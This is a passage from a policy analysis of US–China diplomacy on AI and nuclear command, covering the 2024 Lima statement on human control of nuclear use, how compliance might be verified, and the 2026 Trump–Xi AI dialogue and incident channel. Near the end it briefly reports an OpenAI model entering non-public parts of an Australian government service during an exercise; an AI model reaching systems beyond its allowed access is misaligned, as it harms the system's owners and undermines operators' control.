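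By May 2024 China had not given a substantive answer to the proposals or agreed to a second meeting. Its embassy in Washington told the United States to "stop its megaphone diplomacy" and called on the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts (Hammer, 2024, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*).

China announced the suspension on 17 July. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). The State Department replied that linking the two subjects "undermines strategic stability".

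Arms sales to Taiwan are unlikely to be the only reason China suspended the talks. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four sales packages, worth just over $1 billion together, that Washington had approved since the November 2023 meeting. Washington approved nearly two-thirds of that value in June 2024, after China had declined to meet again. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* (Kulacki 2024) argues that both delegations had left Washington disappointed. The Americans had wanted transparency, and the Chinese had seen no sign that the United States would stop treating their country as a strategic competitor. China also had a proposal on promising not to use nuclear weapons first. Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins told senators in May 2024 that American agencies still had to consider it.

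The work on AI and nuclear weapons continued despite the suspension, probably because Sullivan and Wang Yi were handling it themselves. China was now willing to discuss one nuclear risk but not the others, a small step toward the compartmentalisation Sullivan had asked for in 2023.

### Why China agreed

Sullivan estimated that the negotiation took more than a year, which would mean it began before Woodside. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he instead said "nearly a year", which would put the start after Woodside.

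Neither government has explained why China accepted a principle in November that it had declined to sign in September. According to the White House transcript, reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed. He replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left them "to fill in the gaps".

China may have agreed to the Lima sentence but not the Seoul blueprint because the sentence is narrower. The blueprint covered every action critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision, so China could agree to it without accepting any rule for its warning sensors or communications. China could also publish its own account of the Lima meeting with Biden, whereas in Seoul it would have been endorsing a text at a summit hosted by an American ally. Beijing may also have wanted to settle something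 with Biden before Trump took office, but no Chinese official has said so.

### Four accounts of one meeting

The American account is the White House (2024) readout of the meeting. Chinese government websites carried three accounts in English on 17 November. The first, timestamped 8:28, was China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Xinhua's two-sentence news item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), followed at 9:55. At 12:04 the ministry published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which a spokesperson set out the "common understandings" in more detail.

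| | American readout | First Chinese readout | Chinese news item | Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in the nuclear sentence | "affirmed" | "stressed" | "stressed" | "affirmed" |
| Nuclear sentence mentions AI | No | No | Yes | No |
| International cooperation on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI risks and safety | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Caution in developing military AI | Yes | No | No | Yes |

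The sentence on nuclear weapons is the same in the American readout and both ministry texts except for the verb, so the two sides had probably agreed on the English wording beforehand, which they had not done at Woodside.

China's first readout did not mention that the presidents had discussed military AI. The spokesperson gave an overview the same morning, saying that the presidents had stressed the need for "a prudent and responsible attitude" when developing AI for military purposes, which closely matches the American text. The omission may have been editorial, since the first readout deals mostly with Xi's general views on the relationship and the spokesperson introduced the overview as a way to "share a bit more". Either way, China had now publicly acknowledged a shared need to deal with AI risks, which its announcement from Woodside had not mentioned.

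Xinhua wrote that the presidents wanted to maintain "human control, instead of AI," over the decision. The governments' own sentences do not include "instead of AI", although those sentences appear among others about AI, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the statement was about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". Read literally, the governments' version is broader because it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger that used no AI. It also means neither side has to define AI.

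### What the sentence covers

The Lima sentence is much narrower than the American policy, though some accounts treat the two as the same. Liang, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Biden and Xi had "renewed their commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle", but China had not previously made that commitment.

The Lima sentence "affirmed the need" to maintain human control, which, like the wording at Woodside, expressed only an opinion. In 2022 the three Western governments had written "we will maintain", which is a promise. When Sullivan later said on PBS that the two countries "would ensure" that AI was never given the decision, he made the Lima sentence sound like a promise too. The word "maintain" in the Lima sentence also implies that humans already had control in both countries, so neither government had to change anything.

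The Lima sentence does not specify which human must make the decision. American policy names the President, but a general or a submarine captain using authority delegated in advance would also satisfy the sentence. The Deccan Herald article reported that some countries see a possible deterrent in computers that could retaliate after an attack had killed the national leadership. A leader who switched on such a system could argue that a human had made the decision in advance. Biden and Xi did not define human control, so it is unclear whether this would count.

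The meaning of "control" is just as uncertain. Suppose a computer will launch missiles in two minutes unless an officer cancels the order. The officer has some control, but is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop" because the launch doesn't require the officer's approval. In December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The same objection applies to the Lima wording.

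The largest gap in the Lima sentence is that it covers only "the decision". Suppose software reports 20 approaching missiles, rates the chance of a false alarm at 1 percent and recommends a response. The President has ten minutes to decide and approves it. If no analyst had looked at the sensor data, this would still satisfy the Lima sentence, but it would break the American policy, which requires a person in any action critical to informing the decision. The Lima sentence would also let software choose the targets beforehand and transmit the order afterwards.

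Militaries are more likely to want AI at these stages. The European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank in London, reports that all five NPT nuclear powers are considering AI for functions that might directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025), the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, writes that "thorny questions remain" about how information is "aggregated and provided to leaders".

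The words "to use nuclear weapons" exclude steps short of use, such as raising the alert level or moving missile launchers out of their bases. They also exclude a decision to stop a nuclear war, which the American policy covers. The sentence does not cover conventional weapons, although an AI-guided strike on an early-warning radar could cause a crisis in which a leader considers using nuclear weapons. The presidents' separate sentence on military AI would apply to that strike, but in it they called only for care.

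None of the four accounts requires either government to report how it keeps humans in control, to consult the other before changing its procedures, or to meet again on the subject. In Lima, Sullivan said responsible nuclear powers ought to work toward further steps, but that he was "not projecting that there will be" any.

### Whether the statement was worth a year of negotiation

The statement mattered to Sullivan because China had agreed to it at all. China had never made this statement before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). At the Lima briefing, Sullivan argued that "you need to start somewhere" and that human control over nuclear use was a good place to begin. He later wrote that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral agreement on AI and nuclear weapons would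 "open daylight" between Moscow and Beijing.

One objection to the statement is that it ruled out something neither country was about to do. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he did not believe there was "an imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and on PBS he called the agreement "relatively low hanging fruit". *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says more generally that governments' nuclear diplomacy has kept concentrating on the single principle of a human in the loop while AI has advanced quickly.

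The slow negotiation does not show that the sentence demanded much of China, though Sullivan's defenders can fairly argue that China would otherwise have agreed to it sooner. Chinese officials may have had no objection to human control but disliked accepting an American proposal. If so, the negotiators overcame distrust without changing either side's nuclear plans. That would still support Sullivan's narrower claim that the two governments can reach an agreement on AI risk while competing.

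The evidence for a split between China and Russia is weaker. In December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". Its report for the 2026 NPT review conference gave human judgment a "decisive role" in nuclear matters, according to the Arms Control Association's machine translations. Russia made these statements on its own and in its own words, but they show little difference in principle between its position and China's. Sullivan could count this as a success if Lima had influenced Russia, but no public evidence shows that it did.

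A better argument for the statement is its timing, since governments can more easily renounce a system that nobody has built than one their armed forces already depend on. But the same reasoning favours setting rules for AI in warning and assessment now, while the nuclear powers are still considering how to use it there.

Sullivan also called the statement a foundation for further work, and the record on that is mixed. He had no assurance that Trump's team would carry the agreement forward. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice or enforce it. But China returned to the principle in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. That wording, which China published unilaterally, has no agreed definition either,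 but it covers more than the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement could be most useful inside the two governments. If a Chinese or American commander proposed automatic retaliation, opponents could point out that their president had publicly rejected the idea. But they could not use the statement against a proposal to let software judge, without human review, whether an attack was under way.

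## What monitoring human control over nuclear weapons would have needed

To verify the Lima sentence, each government would have needed to see how the other decides to launch a nuclear weapon, which is among the secrets both guard most closely. The sentence also covers only one of the seven steps from sensor to launch. Software could perform most of the tasks in the other six while a person still formally made the decision.

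### From sensor to launch

The seven steps are detection of an attack, assessment of whether it is real, preparation of options, decision, authentication (confirming that the order came from someone entitled to give it), transmission to the crews, and execution (the launch).

| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out a missile's heat or radar trace and track it | No |
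| Assessment | Combine sensor reports and estimate whether an attack is real | No |
| Options | Rank targets and responses and predict their results | No |
| Decision | Recommend an action, or take it | Yes |
| Authentication | Recognise the person giving the order | Only by implication |
| Transmission | Route the order around damaged or jammed links | No |
| Execution | Plan a missile's flight path, or launch it without a crew | No |

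Some of this automation already exists. American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). More than 60 specialists met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear risk, and they noted that AI was already part of some components of nuclear command, control and communications (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). But the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin writes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025).

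Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how nuclear states use cryptography to make sure their forces act only on genuine orders. A valid code proves that the sender had the code, not that the sender was human. If a program could use the codes, every crew would accept its order as genuine, so a monitor would have to know who or what has access to the codes.

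A ban on AI anywhere in NC3 would be the simplest rule to state, but the United States would be unlikely to accept it. A former White House official told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the idea was "profoundly wrong", because AI would greatly help early warning and only the President's decision had to stay human. Under any rule that permits AI in warning systems, finding AI there would not prove a violation, so monitors would have to find out what the people working with it actually do.

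### How a person can be in charge without deciding

A leader can satisfy the Lima sentence by approving a recommendation that no analyst has checked. Lin imagines the extreme case, in which software alone turns the satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation. The leader then knows only what the software reports about the attack and has no independent way to check it.

Two false alarms show why human control matters. In November 1979, a training tape ended up on a live American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the same sensor data as a real attack, so somebody had to look beyond those data to recognize the error. Lin thinks an AI that judged only the data would almost certainly have reported an attack. In 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly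 because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles.

In the SIPRI paper *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note that developers have few nuclear crises from which to train a system. An enemy could also corrupt the training data. The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, whom they quote, worries that officials may doubt such a system in an emergency even when it is right, because nobody can see how it reaches its conclusions.

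Leaders also have very little time to decide. Some nuclear states plan for launch on warning, which means firing their missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. As an illustration, if a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection and assessment take eight, and sending and carrying out an order takes ten, the leader has 12 minutes to decide. If a submarine fires from closer and the missile arrives in 15 minutes, there isn't enough time to launch on warning. With so few minutes, a leader can do little more than accept or reject a recommendation.

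If faster software cut detection and assessment from eight minutes to four, the leader in the first case would have 16 minutes to think. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that automation can give leaders more time in this way. But staff may use the saved minutes to respond sooner, and SIPRI (2025) warns that pressure for faster reactions could increase the risk of miscalculation. A panellist at the Washington meeting said that slowness can itself calm a crisis, because it gives diplomats time to talk. SIPRI points out that when the United States, Britain and France promised human control in their 2022 paper, they also promised procedures giving leaders "sufficient time" to gather information, whereas the Lima sentence does not mention time.

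### An experiment on automation bias

Even with time and good information, people may rely too heavily on a computer's advice, a tendency known as automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested for it among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. The public's answers came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

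Participants first learned how to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's, then identified the aircraft in several scenarios. After each first answer, most received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers varied how well tested or trained they said the adviser was, and chose at random whether its advice was right. In a control condition, participants got no advice and their first answer was final.

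Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets were less likely than members of the public to misjudge the advice, and that their trust in the algorithm was closer to the level it warranted. They suggest that military education and experience with AI may help people judge when to trust a machine, but say their study cannot prove this. The cadets were volunteers, and about 45 percent of those invited completed the survey.

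The result is encouraging for the officers who assess warnings, since armed forces can train them. It is much less informative about presidents, who may have had little practice with warning systems. The volunteers were also filling in a 12-minute survey about aircraft, and the pressure of an incoming missile could make the bias stronger or weaker.

Making the software more accurate may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose warning system had been right for ten years might therefore be badly prepared for an error.

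People also err by distrusting machines. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study that found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in military decisions, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. The aversion was weaker when the software explained its recommendation.

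AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always come down to political decisions. That is a good reason to doubt that a leader would follow a computer's unprompted recommendation to go to war. It is less reassuring when the computer reports that a war has already begun, because the political decision then depends on a technical claim that only the warning system can supply.

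### What each measure would show

The Lima sentence is too vague to monitor, so suppose Biden and Xi had agreed on a two-part rule. First, neither country may launch a nuclear weapon without a new order from a living person authorized to give it. Second, trained officers must examine the original sensor data before anyone tells the leader that an attack is under way. An automatic retaliation system would break the first part, and Lin's chain would break the second.

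The two governments could have used seven kinds of measure to check this rule.

| Measure | What it would show | What it would miss | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of doctrine and definitions | What each side means by a human decision | Whether the armed forces follow the doctrine | Who can order a launch, and perhaps who succeeds a dead leader |
| Declarations of NC3 functions that use AI | Each side's own account of where it uses AI | False declarations and later changes | Which functions depend on software |
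| Staged demonstrations of launch procedures | People's role in the procedure on display | Any second procedure that bypasses them | How long a launch takes |
| Managed access to selected equipment | Whether one device needs a person to operate it | Software elsewhere in the network | Parts of the equipment's design |
| Observed exercises | How officers respond to a machine's warning | How they would behave in a real crisis | Reaction times and working habits |
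| Incident notices | Failures that a government chooses to report | Failures that it hides | Weaknesses in its warning system |
| Intelligence | Things the other side did not mean to reveal | Well-protected systems | The accuser's sources, if it publishes the evidence |

The two countries would first have needed to exchange definitions, because they use the term NC3 differently. In China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems, according to Su and colleagues, while the American definition covers all the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. Su and colleagues take the Chinese meaning from a study by an American body, the China Aerospace Studies Institute. India has shown that a nuclear state can describe its command structure without revealing launch codes. In January 2003 it announced that only a political council could authorise nuclear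 use and that a separate executive council would provide advice.

For the declarations, the two governments could have started from a list that the Washington participants drew up in 2026. It names eight areas where AI can enter the nuclear enterprise:

- research and development
- situation monitoring, which includes early warning
- decision-making
- planning
- communications
- diagnostics and maintenance
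- force management, such as training and logistics
- force direction, which ranges from better communications to automated launch.

Each government would state whether it used AI in each area and what a person had to do before anyone acted on the AI's output. It could answer fully on maintenance, which the Federation of American Scientists counts among the lower-risk uses, and more briefly on early warning. The most important answer for the first part of the rule would be the one on force direction, where a government with an automatic launch system would have to admit it or lie.

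At a staged demonstration, visiting officers could watch a crew receive a practice order, check its codes and go through the launch procedure without a live missile. This would confirm that the crew had a real task and knew how to do it. But the host would choose which procedure to show, and could leave an automatic launch system switched off or in another building. The demonstration would also reveal how many minutes the crew needed, which would help an attacker.

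Managed access would be more useful if the human step were physical. For example, each launch console could have a switch that someone had to close by hand, on a circuit that no computer could complete. An inspector could trace the wiring with simple instruments while covers hid everything else. If a country had many identical consoles, inspectors could choose one at random, as they chose missiles under New START. Nuclear states have cooperated on related hardware before. Su and colleagues mention permissive action links, which stop anyone from arming or launching a weapon without a code. But a hand-operated switch would not help with the second part of the rule, because the person closing it might be acting on an alarm that no officer had checked.

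Observed exercises are the only measure here that could test for automation bias directly. The organisers could feed false attacks into a copy of the warning system and see whether the officers recognised them as false. They would need many trials, because officers who wrongly followed the software once in every 25 false attacks would still get through 20 trials without a mistake 44 percent of the time (0.96²⁰). The host would also probably send its best officers, and everyone would know that no real missiles were coming.

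An incident notice rule would require each government to tell the other when software had wrongly reported an attack or interfered with a launch order. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for AI-related operations, building on the Moscow–Washington link of 1963 and a 2013 agreement on cyber incidents. As with other AI incidents, a government could hide a false alarm that had no effect outside its own command post. But if the alarm had sent bomber crews to their aircraft or missile launchers out of their bases, satellites might have detected the movement, and the other government could ask why it had received no notice.

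Intelligence agencies would look for contracts, technical papers, intercepted conversations and people willing to talk. They might well learn that a company had sold warning software to China's missile force. They would have more trouble learning whether officers checked the software's output, because that depends on daily habit as well as written orders. Breaking into the command network would provide the best evidence but would also be the most dangerous way to get it.

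### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Satellites could detect the construction of submarines and missile silos, but they cannot detect software. Two command posts could look identical from above and from inside even if one sent every alarm to an officer and the other sent it straight to the leader. An automatic retaliation system might do nothing visible for decades, because it would act only after an attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system during the Cold War. The Western public learned of it only after the Soviet collapse.

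Inspectors who could enter the building would need to read the code running on the computers, and Lin thinks a determined host could easily disguise what the code was for. Even undisguised code reveals little about modern AI, because a trained model consists of a vast set of numbers, and nobody can generally tell from them how it will respond to a new input. Inspectors could test the model on sample data, but they could never try every situation it might encounter.

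The host could also change the software after the inspectors left, just as missile crews could have reloaded their targets after the 1998 pledge. Inspectors could record the software's cryptographic fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the program) and compare it with a new one on the next visit. That would work only if they trusted the machine that calculated the fingerprint and knew about every other computer on the network. The host would also need to repair its software regularly, so the fingerprint would change for innocent reasons.

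A country might break the rule without planning to. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "function creep", in which a tool approved for a low-risk task is gradually used for more sensitive ones. A program that began by sorting sensor data might later rate each alarm, and busy officers might stop checking the underlying data. The country's declaration would then be false, even though no one had ordered a violation.

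Openness also carries military risks. An enemy with a list of the functions that depend on AI would know which data to corrupt and which links to jam. If it knew how long officers took to assess an alarm, it could more easily plan an attack that left them too little time. A state that found foreign hackers in its command network could not be sure whether they were checking compliance or preparing to disable it. Su and colleagues report that Chinese and American experts have discussed this danger and listed risks that included spying on NC3 networks and attacks on systems with both civilian and military uses.

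A government might have reasons to break the rule. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* expects most nuclear states to avoid further automation of warning and command, except those that fear losing their ability to strike back. Schwartz and Horowitz found another motive in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public. In limited circumstances, a nuclear threat was more credible when an automated system would carry it out, because the leader could not back down. A government that automated for this reason would have to tell its rival about the system, which would reveal the violation. A government that only wanted to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack could keep its system secret.

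### How much a clean report is worth

These limits matter because an inspection that finds no violation reassures the other side only if it would probably have found one had it existed. Suppose American officials believe there is a 90 percent chance that China is complying. Suppose also that an inspection wrongly reports a violation 5 percent of the time when there is none. The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well such an inspection would work.

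Imagine 1,000 cases like this. In 900 of them China is complying, and the inspectors give a clean report in 855 and a false alarm in 45. In the other 100 China is cheating. If the inspectors catch only 10 percent of violations, they miss 90. They would therefore give 945 clean reports, of which 855 would be correct:

855 ÷ (855 + 90) = 90.5 percent

The officials began at 90 percent, so the inspection has told them almost nothing. If the inspectors catch 80 percent of violations, they miss only 20:

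855 ÷ (855 + 20) = 97.7 percent

The chance that China is cheating has now fallen from 10 percent to 2.3 percent.

| | Catches 10% of violations | Catches 80% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in compliance after a clean report | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Chance that a reported violation is real | 18% | 64% |

The weak inspection would do harm because 45 of the 55 accusations it produced in the 1,000 cases would be false. An accused government would have good reason to call the accusation unfounded, and the two sides could end up trusting each other less. Even with the strong inspection, more than a third of the accusations would be false, so the governments would need a way to investigate an accusation before either responded.

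Repeating a weak inspection helps less when each visit is likely to miss the same violation. Ten clean reports in a row would raise belief in compliance to about 94 percent if each inspection had an independent chance of catching a violation, but inspections for hidden software usually would not. If inspectors missed a program because it ran in a building they never entered, they would miss it on every visit. Combining different measures would work better, since a program hidden from inspectors might still appear in a contract or in an engineer's account.

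Officials' starting beliefs matter too. Those who thought China was as likely to be cheating as complying would raise their confidence in its compliance from 50 to only 51 percent after a clean report from the weak inspection, and to 83 percent after one from the strong inspection. A government that already distrusted its rival would therefore need the most intrusive checks.

Declarations and staged demonstrations are probably near the weak end of this range, because the government being checked controls what the other side sees. Managed access could work much better on a narrow question, such as whether a switch works by hand. None of the seven measures seems likely to detect 80 percent of violations of the whole rule.

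### Who thinks it could work

Lin, the clearest sceptic, calls any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable" and advises states to restrain their own use of AI without relying on a rival's promises. His argument is strongest against a ban on some kind of software, since inspectors cannot prove that a program exists nowhere. It is weaker against a rule that requires people to do something, because officers can at least show that they have the training, equipment and time to do it.

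Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, has started a project to find measures that Beijing might accept. The paper calls the usual obstacles real but "frequently overstated". Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date as fast as AI changes. Much AI also comes from private companies whose testing practices are partly public, and governments could refer to those more easily than to secret programmes. Referring to these practices would help the governments write a rule, but would not show either one whether the other was following it inside a command post.

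Most other proposals do not include verification. Su and colleagues recommend national declarations on AI in nuclear systems and would like the UN Security Council to endorse such commitments. They also favour banning autonomous nuclear weapon systems while none is known to be in operation. The Federation of American Scientists lists gradual confidence-building measures among its policy options and warns against assuming that governments can easily copy the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that even the United States and China might share an interest in an agreement on human involvement in early warning, the step where the Lima sentence is weakest.

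The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its own systems for ways AI could cause an accident. Such a review needs no foreign access and could find faults that an outside inspector would miss. The United States and China would each have to take the other's results on trust, though they could exchange the questions their reviewers asked.

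Chinese specialists have taken part in some of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* draws on talks from 2022 to 2024 among experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. It proposes that the five governments start with joint political declarations. Lu, a Chinese scholar, also shares American scholars' concern about opaque systems. But none of these proposals includes opening a Chinese or American command post to foreigners, which would be much harder than agreeing on a danger.

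Even without admitting inspectors, the two governments could have gone further in November 2024 by exchanging written statements on whether any system could launch nuclear weapons without a new order from a living person, and whether an officer examined the original sensor data before the leader heard of an attack. Either government could have lied, but its statement would have given its rival's intelligence agencies specific claims to test.

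## From Lima to Shenzhen: the Trump–Xi AI agreements of 2025–2026

The talks that Biden and Xi had promised at Woodside stopped when Biden left office in January 2025, and the two governments did not agree to resume them for sixteen months. In 2026 Trump and Xi met three times and reached some understanding on AI each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to open a dialogue. In Washington in September, they scheduled the next exchange for November and agreed to create an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI events. In Shenzhen in November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions.

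### Sixteen months without talks

Sullivan, who had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, told the Los Angeles Times that Lima had been "a breaking of the seal". He blamed the gap that followed on the new administration's "far more laissez-faire" view of AI. Sullivan is not neutral, but Trump has said similar things. When Fox News asked Trump in May 2026 about guardrails with China, he said it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He added that he still wanted "some guardrails".

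The two governments did negotiate about AI during the gap, but mostly about chip exports and computing power, according to Geopolitechs. The Lima sentence fared better than the dialogue because it required no meetings, and each government kept endorsing human control in its own documents. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still described Lima as "the only concrete bilateral AI understanding to date".

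The administration seems to have changed its mind because models became more powerful. Sullivan told the Times in May 2026 that the lack of interest had "all changed in the past few weeks". That month Bessent told CNBC that Anthropic's Mythos model had brought a sudden jump in ability, and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He wanted the two countries to agree on practices that would keep such models away from "non-state actors". Rivals can discuss this danger more easily than limits on their own forces, because a criminal group with a powerful model threatens both.

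### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists Chinese orders for 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* (2026) reported.

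American officials confirmed this only in interviews. Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about AI. When the interviewer asked whether guardrails might follow, he said, "That could be."

China had also been firmer than the United States about holding talks under Biden. The Asia Society saw the American silence in May as an early sign that Washington was less ready than Beijing to run a dialogue. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a broader difference between the two governments' accounts of the summit, in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing "a doctrine". The silence may also have a simpler explanation, since the White House addressed its fact sheet to American workers, farmers and industry, and an AI dialogue with China would not have brought them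 any sales.

The idea also had opponents in Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and said a channel would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

Neither government had an obvious office to run the talks. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" between the officials who know how to test advanced models and those who hold power. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), cannot block a model's release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days in the job. Bessent had the president's confidence, but the Treasury has few AI staff. China had no agency with clear authority to assess the risks of advanced models. The Asia Society expected any lasting arrangement to take at least one to two years.

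In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a process for deciding when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order could have supplied one of the definitions missing since Woodside, but the test that sets the threshold is classified, so American officials could not easily offer it to China as a shared definition.

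### Washington, September 2026

The new dialogue began as part of the trade negotiations. On the weekend before Xi's state visit, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, where the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Lonergan quotes Bessent as explaining that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

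Trade negotiators have an advantage over the diplomats who met in Geneva because they keep meeting. The September consultations were their eighth round. But they do not command armed forces or test AI models, and a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks. China similarly suspended the nuclear talks in 2024, citing arms sales to Taiwan.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. China's readout of his meeting with Trump mentioned only continuing the dialogue. The White House published a more definite list of outcomes late on Friday 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, followed on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news article, quotes both.

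| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

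The sentences otherwise match so closely that officials must have agreed on most of the wording beforehand, as they had in Lima. China had therefore accepted a date and a channel, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) repeated both.

The two governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This may be only a matter of taste, but it could later give a government a way to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so the government could argue that the system responsible was not a superintelligence.

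China's September readout also included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan reads as an echo of Lima. The statement covers far more than nuclear weapons but is even harder to apply, because a factory robot, a chatbot and a missile-warning system are all AI, and a person controls each in a different sense.

Separately, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The governments did not explain how this would fit with the AI channel. If a software failure caused a naval drone to ram a Chinese ship, American officials might have two lines to call on, or each office might assume the other was calling.

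### What the incident channel lacks

According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that the two countries were setting up a direct line to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the line, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

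A case from June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The known damage was small, but a similar model could have entered a Chinese system, and it is unclear whether the United States would have to warn China about such a case.

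Washington would also have to learn of an incident before it could pass on a warning. Bessent said in May that American companies' cooperation with the government on AI safety had been entirely voluntary. A company that feared bad publicity might report late or not at all, so the American government could fail to pass on a warning in time without breaking its word.

Suppose the model had entered a Chinese power company's network instead. Chinese engineers would find the intrusion in their own records and might take it for an American attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation, but only if Chinese officials believed it, and they might not, because a government caught hacking on purpose could also blame a runaway model. To tell an accident from a deliberate attack, they would want the developer's logs, which neither September text gives them a right to see.

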